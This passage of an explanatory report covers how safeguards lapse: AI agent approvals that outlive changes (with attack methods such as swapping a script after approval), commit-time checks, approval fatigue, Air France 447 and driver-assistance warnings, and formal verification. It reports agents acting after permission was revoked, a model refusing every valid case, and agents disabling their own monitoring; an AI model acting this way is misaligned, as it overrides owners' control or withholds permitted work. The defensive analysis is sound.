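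In the messaging tasks, the gap between two such steps averaged 1.7 seconds, mostly because the model had to interpret one result before taking the next step. Combining both steps in a single tool cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. This helps when the agent does the checking itself, but it doesn't make a person's approval any more recent, and that approval may be hours old when the agent uses it.

### Seventeen repaired flaws

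Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 published security notices about approval flaws that the makers of three agent products have since repaired. The products are OpenClaw, the coding editor Cursor, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. In five of the flaws, an approval outlived a change:

| Product | What the user approved | What changed before it ran |
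|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An entry for an external tool server | The command in the entry |
| OpenClaw | Running a script | The script's contents |
| OpenClaw | A command | The program that the command's name referred to |
| OpenClaw | A working folder | The folder that a link pointed to |
| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The policy, which had become stricter |

GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw that let someone obtain approval to run a script, rewrite the file, and then run the new contents under the old approval. OpenClaw did not detect the change because the text of the approved command stayed the same.

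Cursor had a similar problem with a longer lapse. According to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), the editor trusted an approved entry indefinitely, even after someone changed it. An attacker with write access to a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with a malicious command that ran every time the colleague opened Cursor. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the official record of the flaw, notes that the swap triggered no warning or new approval request. Since version 1.3, Cursor requires new approval whenever the entry changes.

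In the other 12 flaws, the approval had never covered what the product did, and nothing changed between the approval and the action. For example, OpenClaw displayed a command without some of its arguments, and it applied an approval for one machine to another. Claude Code extended a user's trust in one folder to the automatic commands of a different folder. A check that the approval was still in effect would have passed in all of these cases, so the product also needed to compare the approval with the exact action.

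Each fix checks only one fact, so a variation of the flaw may need another fix. The 17 notices don't show how common such flaws are, and 13 of them concern OpenClaw.

Agent frameworks have similar gaps. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval feature and OpenHands run an approved action without rechecking the approval or the facts behind it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports an audit of such software. Three systems tied the approval to the exact action, one did so partly and four did not, counting only the eight systems where the audit could measure this. In five systems, one approval could authorise the same action twice if someone restored the session to an earlier state, because the approval had no expiry or one-time identifier of its own. The audit covers each system's documented approval feature, but developers can add their own checks.

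### What agents do when permission changes

An agent might avoid these errors if it noticed that its permission had changed. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that made lasting changes to simulated services. The instructions allowed a change only while the owner's approval and the conditions it was based on still held. After the agent's first preparation step, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions.

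Each model faced two such changes per task, for a total of 36 runs under each of three arrangements. The agent received no signal, received a factual notice with the result of its preparation step, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without valid permission.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
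|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse refused some of the requests.

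The results for runs without a signal make the models look worse than they are. In 22 of these 36 runs, the agent had no tool that could have revealed the change, so finishing the task was bound to be unauthorised. In the other 14, rereading the record would have revealed it. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those 14 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9, so neither model reliably rechecked.

A notice that approval had lapsed worked much better than a status tool for every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked the status almost every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 stopped whenever it received a notice but used the tool in only a third of its runs, so its problem was evidently that it didn't check. Operators who can send notices should therefore do so rather than rely on the agent to check.

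A notice that approval has been withdrawn also has to reach the model before the model sends the change. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised runs with a notice, the model sent the change together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it.

Ordinary measures of success don't reveal that an agent acted after its approval lapsed. In three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission immediately before the agent's first change to an account. Four of the models made the change anyway in all three of their runs, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

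### A grant check at publication

The alternative is for the service that carries out the action to check the permission independently of the agent. Santos-Grueiro tried this in a coding study. Agents running in OpenHands fixed old bugs in Requests, a software library, and then published the result. After the agent had read the approval to publish, the owner silently revoked it.

GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models each did two tasks twice, making 12 runs per arrangement. When the publishing service checked only that the code was the expected version, it allowed all 12 publications even though the owner had revoked the grant, meaning the permission for that publication. When it also checked the grant, it blocked all 12. With both checks, it still allowed all 12 publications in a comparison where the owner had not revoked anything.

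The 12 unauthorised publications are unsurprising, since that service didn't check the grant. The agents' instructions included a command for checking the approval's status, but no agent used it before first trying to publish. In the 12 runs where the service refused, the agents followed their instructions and published to a separately approved test environment in 11, and stopped in the other. All the code passed its tests, including the code that nobody had permission to publish. Gemma and Qwen rarely got as far as publishing, so their results provide little evidence about the check.

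### A permission nobody gave

A service can check only genuine, current records and still allow something that nobody approved. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that wants to update ticket 42 in a support system. Suppose the update closes a customer's complaint:

1. The ticket is at version 7. The owner gives approval 3 to close it.
2. The customer adds a message, which moves the ticket to version 8.
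3. The owner gives approval 4 to close the ticket at version 8.
4. The owner reads the message properly and revokes approval 4. Nobody revokes approval 3, which was for the old version.
5. The agent asks the service to close the ticket.

A poorly designed service checks separately whether there is a live approval to close the ticket and whether a record ties any approval to the current version, version 8. Approval 3 satisfies the first check, and the record issued with approval 4 satisfies the second. The service therefore closes the complaint, even though approval 4, the only approval for version 8, has been revoked.

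The mistake is in the order of two logical quantifiers. If J stands for an approval with its supporting records and k for a requirement, the service should test whether

∃J ∀k: J meets k

which means that a single approval meets every requirement. The careless service tests whether

∀k ∃J: J meets k

which means that for every requirement there is some approval that meets it, possibly a different one each time. The remedy is for every record to name the approval it belongs to, so that the service can reject a mixture.

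This error appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in the 17 repaired flaws. But it can arise without an attacker whenever one service keeps the approvals, another keeps the tickets, and a third program collects the answers.

### Five things that must hold at commit

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. An action may take effect only if at least one approval meets all the applicable requirements at the moment of commit:

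| Requirement | For closing ticket 42 |
|---|---|
| The approval is live | The owner has approved closing ticket 42 and has not withdrawn the approval |
| The facts behind it still hold | The ticket is at the version for which the owner gave the approval |
| Earlier steps are complete | Any second review that the policy requires has finished |
| The action matches the approval | The request closes ticket 42 and not ticket 99 |
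| The route is still allowed | Nobody has cancelled the part of the job that sent the request |

The five flaws in which something changed mostly violate the first two requirements, and the 12 mismatches violate the fourth. One valid approval is enough, even if others have lapsed. If the owner had left approval 4 in place, the agent could have closed the ticket even though approval 3 was outdated. A rule that stopped at the first lapsed approval would therefore cause needless missed releases.

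### Why checking just before commit is not enough

Suppose the service confirms the approval at 10:09:59 and closes the ticket at 10:10:00. If the owner withdraws the approval in between, the check has succeeded but the action is unauthorised. Checking closer to the time of the action shortens this gap but doesn't remove it.

Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawn approvals using separate approval and ticket services. Two of the designs reread both services shortly before writing to the ticket. They refused all 15 requests when the owner had withdrawn approval before the check, but allowed all 15 when the owner withdrew it between the check and the write. Santos-Grueiro deliberately timed the withdrawals to fall in that gap, so the results show that the gap exists, but not how often owners withdraw approval during it.

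An approval can lapse between the check and the action unless the two form one indivisible step. If one service holds both the approval and the ticket the agent is changing, it can lock both records, check the approval, write the change and unlock them. A withdrawal then takes effect either before the check, in which case the service doesn't make the change, or after the change is complete.

When different services hold the records, the approval service can issue a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact action. The ticket service uses up the reservation in the same step that writes the change. In the test, this design refused all 15 requests with the badly timed withdrawal because the owner withdrew the approval before the approval service issued the reservation.

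If the owner withdraws the approval after the reservation exists, the action can still go ahead until the reservation expires. The longest possible delay between issue and use is

τ + 2ε

where τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the most that either service's clock may be wrong. With a lifetime of 1 second and clocks accurate to 1 millisecond, an approval could survive its withdrawal by up to 1.002 seconds. That is a real lapse, but a short one with a known limit. For an irreversible payment, the designer might still prefer reservations that the owner can cancel, which take more coordination between the services.

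LangChain shows the model the state of a ticket when the model requests a change, waits for a person to approve, and then carries out the change without giving the model another turn, so a more careful model wouldn't solve the problem of lapsed approvals. In 23 test runs in which the owner changed something during the wait, LangChain carried out all 28 pending changes without valid permission. In matching runs with commit-time checks added, the software refused all 28.

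### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro also proved, with the proof checker Lean, that a system following this rule never commits an action without one complete, valid approval. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the system, and they rest on several assumptions:

- Every protected action passes through the service that checks it.
- The check and the action really are one indivisible step.
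- The policy lists every fact on which the permission depends.
- The services that vouch for those facts are honest and never give two approvals the same identifier.
- Nobody can forge their signatures, and their clocks are accurate enough.

Lean did not check that the actual software matches the model, or that the system recovers correctly from a crash.

The assumption about the policy is probably the hardest to satisfy. An approved deployment script may load other files, and a policy that lists only the script still permits the deployment after those files change. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) found that this happened in 296 of 542 recorded code changes. The developer also cannot rely on an agent to list the relevant files, because an agent in the same paper named five different sets for one task.

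### Delay and refused work

Checking the approval before acting adds little delay. The complete procedure, from checking the approval to writing the change, typically took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro reports that the checking program CommitGate added less than 1 millisecond on average, but the comparison was with a simpler program that used the same reservations. A developer who currently checks nothing would therefore see an added delay closer to the full 50 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the seconds a language model often takes to choose its next step.

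When 16 workers held permission to change the same version of the same record, only one succeeded. Its change created a new version, so the other 15 permissions no longer matched and those workers were refused. Making the permissions last longer didn't help, because they still named the old version.

Some refusals also protect nobody. In one test, the policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so a change to an irrelevant field cancelled the approval. In another, all five models asked for two changes to a ticket at once, and an approver accepted both. The first change created a new version of the ticket, so the service refused the second. The approver presumably wanted both, so the service arguably should have released the second change too. A policy that ties approval to only the relevant facts avoids many such refusals, but leaving out too much recreates the original problem.

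How much work goes undone after a refusal depends partly on the agent. Of 42 runs where an agent could have obtained new permission or corrected its request, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task properly in 30 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. Leaving the whole decision to a cautious model can leave even more work undone. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in only 4 of 215 cases with an explicit warning, but it also refused all 54 cases where everything was in order.

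Asking people to approve the same action again adds requests, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that too many requests lead to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" permissions. A flaw in OpenClaw made such a permission too broad, so "Allow Always" for one exact command also covered the same program with different arguments.

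The objection is strong against a system that asks before every step, but much weaker against commit-time checks. Software can compare versions and targets on its own and involve a person only when a relevant fact has changed. Surapani and colleagues also suggest matching the procedure to the risk, with narrow automatic permissions for harmless reading and a new approval for payments, deletions and deployments. That seems sensible, since one extra question before a deployment is a small burden.

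### Permissions that don't age

Withdrawing an approval protects people only if someone remembers to do it. Many approvals should end automatically when the job is done, but agent systems rarely provide for this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works about agents that keep information between sessions. Only 72 dealt with what gives a stored item the authority to influence an action. The survey found ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to revoke them during use or let them expire.

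A permission can even expand over time. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent can come to treat a user's preference for fast checkout, repeated over many conversations, as permission to buy things without confirmation. Nobody approves this change, and no single moment would prompt an owner to object.

According to the survey by Surapani and colleagues, short-lived access tokens, which expire after a set time, already limit how long an agent can use a permission within one organisation. But their expiry isn't tied to the task. If a token lasts an hour and the agent finishes in five minutes, the permission remains usable for another 55 minutes. In a long job, the token may still be valid at step 47 even though the user changed the plan at step 20.

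Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight. If the user cancels halfway through, the payment permission should end at once, including any copy held by a second agent that handles the payment. They found no standard mechanism for this. It is harder to do when the agents belong to different companies, because no single organisation can then cancel every copy.

Some newer designs tie the permission more closely to the task. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) treats an approval as permission to execute an action once, and the approval becomes invalid if the target, a value or the relevant state changes. Ding and colleagues cite a system in which a sub-agent's authority expires within a fixed time after the agent that created it stops running. A booking agent could combine the two. Its payment permission would cover one named flight at one price and would end soon after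 the booking job stopped, even if the user forgot to cancel the permission.

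## How do people find out that a protection is off?

A person who knows that a light curtain is muted, or that an agent still holds an old permission, can take care or restore the protection. Factories fit lamps that light up when a curtain is muted, and the AI agents in the last section mostly stopped when they were notified that their approval had lapsed. But warnings can also switch off when they are needed. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

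### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. This account follows the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The A330's computers normally keep this "angle of attack" below the stalling point, even if a pilot holds the stick fully back, but they need consistent airspeed readings to do so. Shortly after 2:10, at cruising altitude, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to a mode called alternate law, which still sounds a stall warning but has no protection against stalling.

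The pilot monitoring the instruments read out the change to alternate law. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have understood what the change meant and may still have held the common belief that the aircraft couldn't stall, in which case a stall warning would have made no sense to him.

The warning depends on three angle-of-attack sensors, which need enough airflow to give a meaningful reading. To prevent false warnings, the system discards their readings at measured speeds below 60 knots. The warning therefore sounds when

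max {αᵢ : vᵢ ≥ 60 knots} > α*

where αᵢ is an angle reading, vᵢ is the airspeed measured alongside it and α* is the warning threshold. If all three speeds are below 60 knots, the system has no angle to compare with the threshold, and the warning stays silent however steep the real angle is.

| Time | Flight | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and the pilot pulls the nose up | Sounds briefly, twice |
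| 2:10:51 | The pilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling up | Sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 2:11:45 | The angle of attack exceeds 40 degrees, and all recorded speeds become invalid | Stops |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot pushes the nose down, and the speeds become valid again | Sounds again |

Pushing the nose down was the right response to the stall, but it brought the warning back, and pulling up silenced it. At least twice before the recording ended at 2:14:28, the pilot apparently reacted to the returning warning by pulling up.

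This reversal probably didn't decide the outcome. The BEA believes it was already too late to recover when the captain returned to the cockpit, at about the time the warning stopped. Neither of the other two pilots had mentioned the warning during the 54 seconds it sounded continuously. The 60-knot rule may have done more harm at the start, when the aircraft was still easy to save. The pilot's first inputs should have kept the warning on for several seconds, but it stopped early because some measured speeds had fallen below 60 knots. The BEA suspects such brief warnings led the crew to doubt the later one.

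The warning's silence could mean that the angle was safe or that the system wasn't checking it. A third state, such as a message that the stall warning is unavailable, would distinguish the two, much as "unknown" does for a robotaxi that loses sight of a police officer. Alternatively, the system could keep an active warning on until a valid reading showed a safe angle. On flight 447 such a warning would have continued to the end, because no valid reading after the stall developed was below 35 degrees. But a false warning could also persist until valid readings returned.

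### What pilots think the automation is doing

Mode awareness is knowing what an automated system is doing in its current mode and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied it in airline pilots who used a flight management system, the computer that guides an aircraft along a programmed route. They collected pilots' accounts of their experience and tested in an experiment how well pilots understood the system and kept track of it. The experiment matters because pilots can report only the surprises they noticed.

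In later research on the Airbus A320, pilots again described times when the automation had surprised them, and crews again flew a complete simulated flight. Pilots still made mode errors on this more advanced aircraft. They also had more opportunities to intervene too late or not at all, possibly because the automation did more without pilot input.

One difficulty is the number of modes. AeroSafety World (2008), a magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation, quotes Boeing researchers who counted about 25 on a typical airliner. They found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan. Such a pilot may expect the aircraft to level off at an altitude that the active mode ignores. A pilot can read the correct mode name on the display and still have this misunderstanding.

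Pilots also don't always check the automation mode. In a survey of 276 US airline pilots in AeroSafety World (2010), only 20% said they deliberately checked it after nearly every interruption, such as a problem in the cabin, and another 38% said they did so less than half the time. By contrast, 62% said they nearly always checked that the navigation mode was engaged after reprogramming the route. Pilots evidently check more when they have just changed something themselves, so they may miss a mode change that happens while they are busy with something else. The survey figures are the pilots' own estimates, so the real rates may be lower.

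On Flight 447, the flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back several times, sometimes in a different mode. The only sign of the new mode was a label on the display, which the BEA considers hard to read under such a workload. At times the bars directed the pilot to raise the nose.

### Drivers whose assistance drops out

Some cars switch off their steering assistance when the driver turns the wheel slightly, and others keep it on. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, reports that the Tesla and General Motors systems studied stopped centring the car in its lane, while those from Ford and Nissan continued. In a survey of 1,260 owners, most respondents in all four groups thought their system stayed on, so many Tesla and General Motors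 owners were wrong about when they were steering alone.

A car can also lose its assistance because the camera no longer detects the lane markings. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether the dashboard reports this, using about 11 hours of driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers. They couldn't inspect the software, so they compared the displayed status with a separate camera system and with the driver's steering. They then used a statistical model to estimate each one's error rate from the pattern of agreement among the three.

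| | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of driving | 16,605 | 18,744 | 4,451 |
| Poor lane visibility correctly reported | 46% | 44% | 79% |
| Good lane visibility correctly reported | 75% | 89% | 98% |
| Episodes of poor visibility with no report at all | 50% | 54% | 10% |

The last row counts periods of at least two seconds in which the separate camera system had low confidence. When the dashboard reported such a period, it usually did so immediately, so a driver who sees no report at first will usually not get one later.

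Honda's display reported more of the bad seconds and raised fewer false alarms, which suggests the other displays could report more bad seconds without bothering drivers more often. But the Honda sample was a single model driven on different roads from the others, so the comparison doesn't show whether the car or the conditions made the difference.

In most of the unreported seconds, the driver was already steering, usually through a sharp turn. In the rest, which came to 48 seconds per hour of driving, the driver was leaving the steering to the car. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more than when the dashboard and the camera both indicated that the lane was visible, after adjustment for speed, curves and car model. Some of this difference may be measurement error, because the position was measured by the same camera that had low confidence in what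 it detected. However, Yang and colleagues found a similar difference on roads with clear markings and in daylight, where the readings are more reliable. The recordings came from a collection of difficult driving, so 48 seconds per hour is probably too high for an ordinary trip.

A last-moment warning can leave drivers too little time to react. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* put 32 drivers in a simulator whose steering assistance reached its limit in a curve. All of them moved into the oncoming lane. They first had to get their hands back on the wheel, and their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* tested real cars and found that two models asked the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane, less than half the quickest steering reaction in the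 simulator. The same paper gives an average takeover reaction time of 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 76 m.

Telling drivers about the system in advance may not be enough either. In the simulator study's second test, the car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, and 25 of the 32 drivers failed to override it with the accelerator. At least nine of those 25 had received the kind of information a car manual gives, since only 16 drivers in the study had not.

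A display can instead show continuously what the car detects. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator, where the automation failed without issuing a takeover request. Drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, its planned path, both, or neither. A missing box around a pedestrian indicated that the car had not detected them. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path increased their trust more than the boxes did. Awareness matters more here, because trusting a failing system is dangerous. With four displays and two lighting conditions, each combination had only about six drivers.

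### Permission modes and approval fatigue

Coding agents have modes too. Claude Code, for example, can require the user's approval before each command or file change, rely on an automated check instead, or skip the permission checks. The user switches modes with a key combination in the terminal or a menu in the desktop app, and the interface shows which mode is active.

Users can't tell from the mode's name alone which commands need approval, because they can also store rules that let certain commands run without it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026. Most of these rules were extremely broad, for example allowing any Python program. The automated mode ignores the broad rules, but they apply again as soon as the user leaves it. So a user who switches to manual approval to be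 more careful may reactivate an old rule that allows almost any command.

The active mode can also change without the user choosing it. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans, unless the user or an administrator had set another default. Within a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. Manual approval is safer, but someone who left the agent to work overnight may find it waiting for approval in the morning.

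Manual approval protects people only if they read the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of permission requests unchanged, but most requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which shows that they do object to some of what they are shown. But users can reject a plan for many reasons other than safety, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

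In one experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and in each session replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but six of those the testers rejected.

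Anthropic published these results to justify its new default, and the testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. People with their own files at stake would probably be more careful, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users avoid the requests entirely by starting in the mode that skips permission checks. The muted curtain in a factory comes back on after each pallet, but this mode can leave the checks off for the whole session.

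An agent's statement that a safeguard is on may be false, as OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure illustrates (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A required audit tag in the agent's replies is no better, since in Gamage's tests such tags could persist while the prohibitions faded. The status display should therefore get its information from the program that enforces the safeguard.

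### Which kind of notice works when?

| Notice | Main strength | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Steady indicator | People can check it at any time | Nobody looks, or it shows "normal" when the check isn't running |
| Alarm at the change | It reaches people who aren't looking | It comes too late, competes with other alarms or is over before someone arrives |
| Required acknowledgement | Nothing proceeds without a response | People respond out of habit |
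| Log | It preserves what happened | Nobody reads it in time |

A steady indicator suits a protection that stays off for a while, such as a maintenance bypass, because the next worker on the shift can see it too. The lane display is a steady indicator that fails dangerously, by continuing to show "detected" on poor evidence. A muting lamp can fail similarly if its bulb burns out, because a dark lamp means that the curtain is working. If the lamp were instead lit while the curtain was active, a burned-out bulb would make people cautious. However, workers would be less likely to notice when muting begins, since people notice a light coming on more easily than one going out.

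On Flight 447, many messages appeared after the autopilot disconnected and quickly replaced one another on the screen, but none identified the inconsistent airspeeds. The captain came back about a minute and a half later, when much of this was over, and had to work out what had happened from the instruments and from two colleagues who didn't understand it themselves. An alarm should therefore leave a visible trace for people who arrive late, such as a line that stays on the screen until the protection is back.

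An acknowledgement is stronger in principle, because the system can wait for it. After a muting error, for example, the machine stays stopped until someone resets it. It's weaker in a moving car, where the driver may respond only to stop the reminder. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 drivers during their first month with Tesla's Autopilot, including how they behaved around its attention reminders. IIHS states the general conclusion in the title of *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Requiring a specific action, such as typing the name of the database about to be deleted, makes a habitual response harder, but only if the system asks rarely.

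Logs require almost no attention from people and can reveal a lapse that everyone missed at the time, but they are much less useful to the people at risk. Searchers recovered flight 447's recorders 23 months after the crash, and only then could investigators establish when the stall warning had started and stopped. A log of an agent's actions can help sooner if someone reads it while the damage is still reversible. According to *Auto Mode*, an unofficial guide, Claude Code used to block commands silently but now notifies the user and keeps a list of recently blocked commands, which the user can retry.

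### Do more notices make people less attentive?

The testers' falling rejection rate is a good reason to worry about adding notices. Doubling the approval requests could make people less safe if they read each one less carefully. Pilots face the same danger when they silence the terrain warning because of false alarms.

Some notices, such as a steady indicator or a log, don't interrupt anyone. Even interruptions can help when people have too little to do. NC State's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) reports that prompts about driving improved drivers' performance when they had to take the wheel. In one experiment, prompts unrelated to driving also helped, probably by keeping the drivers' workload at a suitable level. But the prompts didn't help drivers who were absorbed in a demanding task. Many users of coding agents are similarly busy with their own work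 when a request appears.

Filtering approval requests is more promising than reminding users to read them. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter flags 89% of dangerous commands (the rate in Anthropic's test) and 1% of harmless ones (an invented figure). If the system asks only about flagged commands, the user gets about 11 questions instead of 1,000, and roughly one in 12 concerns real danger. The user then has more time and more reason to read each one. The filter would still miss 11% of dangerous commands, so the most damaging actions, such as deleting a production database, should always require approval.

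The same approach works for notices that a protection is off. A planned muting cycle needs only the lamp, since people would soon ignore an alarm that sounded for every pallet. A curtain that stays off after the pallet has gone should trigger an alarm, because that is unusual and someone can still act on it. A driver with half a second left can't act on an alarm, so the car should begin to slow down and alert the driver as soon as its lane detection weakens, while it is still in the middle of the lane.

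## How can the switching be verified?

Engineers can write down exactly when a protection must be in force and check the design against that requirement before anyone relies on it. This lets them find out whether the protection switches off at the wrong time without waiting for a warning lamp or an alarm.

People usually write the requirement in ordinary language first. Ding and colleagues, for example, wrote that their humanoid robot must come to a standstill when something enters the cell's open side or someone presses the emergency stop, and stay there until someone acknowledges a manual reset. A computer can check this requirement only after someone translates it into a formula.

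### The requirement as a formula

The requirement can be a temporal logic formula, like RoboGuard's rules. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) explains that such a formula can state what must be true during execution as well as at the end.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬a | a is false |
| a ∧ b | a and b are both true |
| a → b | If a is true, b is true |
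| G a | a is true now and at every later moment |
| F a | a is true now or at some later moment |
| a U b | b becomes true at some point, and a stays true until then |
| a W b | The same, except that b may never become true, in which case a stays true forever |

Let i mean that something enters the robot's cell, s mean that the stop command is active, and a mean that someone has acknowledged the stop with the opening clear. The robot's requirement is G(i → (s W a)). Replacing W with U would also require that someone eventually acknowledge the stop, which the robot cannot guarantee.

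For constraints in general, let r mean that the release condition holds, t that the trigger indicates it, and c that the constraint is in force. The requirement is:

G(¬r → c)

The switching can be checked against two temporal logic formulas. The first, G(¬r → c), requires the constraint c to be in force whenever the release condition r doesn't hold. It rules out false releases but not missed ones, so a light curtain that never mutes satisfies it. The second, G(r → ¬c), rules out missed releases by requiring the constraint to be off whenever r holds.

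The software can't evaluate r, because whether the opening contains a person is a fact about the factory and not a variable in the program. It can only respond to the trigger, so the most it can guarantee is:

G(¬t → c)

The requirement follows if the trigger is also truthful, which means that G(t → r) holds:

1. G(t → r) is equivalent to G(¬r → ¬t).
2. G(¬r → ¬t) and G(¬t → c) together give G(¬r → c).

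The proof is short and valid, but it assumes G(t → r), which correct code can't guarantee. Waymo's car in Austin may have followed its program exactly when it drove past the school bus, because the remote worker's "No" made t true while r was false. The machine-checked proofs about AI agents' approvals have the same limit, since they assume that the services confirming the facts don't falsify them.

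A designer can make the assumption easier to satisfy by having the constraint switch off only when two triggers both fire. The proof then needs to assume only G((t₁ ∧ t₂) → r), so either trigger may be wrong as long as they are not both wrong at once.

### Expiry and maximum lapse

Some protections have to last only until the release condition has held once:

c W r

This formula suits a danger that can't return, such as radioactivity that has decayed, but it is too weak for a washing machine's door lock. After the drum first stops, the formula allows the door to stay unlocked through every later wash, whereas G(¬r → c) requires the lock to re-engage.

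Timers need a logic that can measure time. With a limit attached to the symbol, G<T c means that the constraint stays in force for the next T seconds, after which a timer may release it. A maximum lapse of L seconds is:

G(¬c → F≤L c)

A requirement that the constraint be back on within L seconds whenever it is off still allows it to be off almost all the time. If L is 8 seconds, a controller could meet the requirement by re-arming a light curtain for a hundredth of a second every 8 seconds, which would leave the curtain off 99.9% of the time. The designer therefore needs another requirement, for example that muting can't begin again until all the muting sensors have cleared.

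### What a delay does to the assumption

Every sensor reports on the past, if only by a few milliseconds. If the trigger may be d seconds behind, t shows only that r was true at some moment in the last d seconds. Writing O≤d r for that weaker fact, the realistic assumption is G(t → O≤d r), and the same two steps prove only:

G(¬O≤d r → c)

The constraint is in force once the release condition has been false for d seconds. Until then, a false release may occur even if the sensor and software work as designed.

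Designers often add a delay to filter out noise. *Formal Verification of Real-Time Function Blocks Using PVS* (2015) gives the example of a shutdown that must happen if a sensor signal stays outside its safe range for more than 350 milliseconds, and must not happen if the signal is outside for less than 250. The researchers' earlier model used ideal timers, which start counting instantly, but real controllers read their inputs at intervals. Suppose a controller reads the sensor every 50 milliseconds and waits 300 milliseconds before it shuts the machine down. If the signal leaves the safe range just after a reading, the controller won't detect it for almost 50 milliseconds, so the shutdown can come almost 350 milliseconds after the signal left the range. That leaves almost no time for the calculation, and a proof with ideal timers would not reveal the problem.

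The usual remedy is a stricter release condition r, such as "nobody can reach the robot before it stops" instead of "nobody is near the robot". A slightly late trigger is then still correct, as long as the distance allows for the delay. The formula for a light curtain's minimum distance includes this allowance, which works because people's walking speed is limited. An owner can withdraw approval from an AI agent at any instant, so no such margin exists, and the check and the action have to be one indivisible step.

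### Checking every sequence of events

In model checking, a computer explores every state that a model of the system can reach. It either confirms the formula or produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that violates it. For systems with timers, the model is often a timed automaton, a set of states with clocks that the transitions between states can test and reset. A simplified automaton for muting with two crossed beams could look like this:

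| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| Armed | Waiting | One sensor detects something (clock x restarts) |
| Waiting | Muted | The other sensor detects something and x ≤ 4 s (clock y restarts) |
| Waiting | Error | x > 4 s |
| Muted | Armed | Either sensor clears |
| Muted | Error | y reaches 8 s |
| Error | Armed | Both sensors are clear and someone resets the machine |

The light curtain is off only in the muted state. A model checker can confirm that no sequence of events keeps the curtain in that state for more than 8 seconds.

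If the engineer adds to the model a person who may interrupt any sensor at any time, and then checks the full requirement G(¬r → c), the checker finds a counterexample in which the person interrupts both sensors within 4 seconds and walks through the muted curtain. The proof succeeds if the engineer assumes that no person produces that pattern, but this assumption is G(t → r) again, and only the placement of the sensors can make it true.

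The model also has to include signals that show when a constraint is switched off. In ABB's muting function, the main safety output is on if the curtain's beams are clear or if muting is active. That output alone can't distinguish a working curtain with clear beams from a muted one, so the model also needs ABB's separate signal for active muting.

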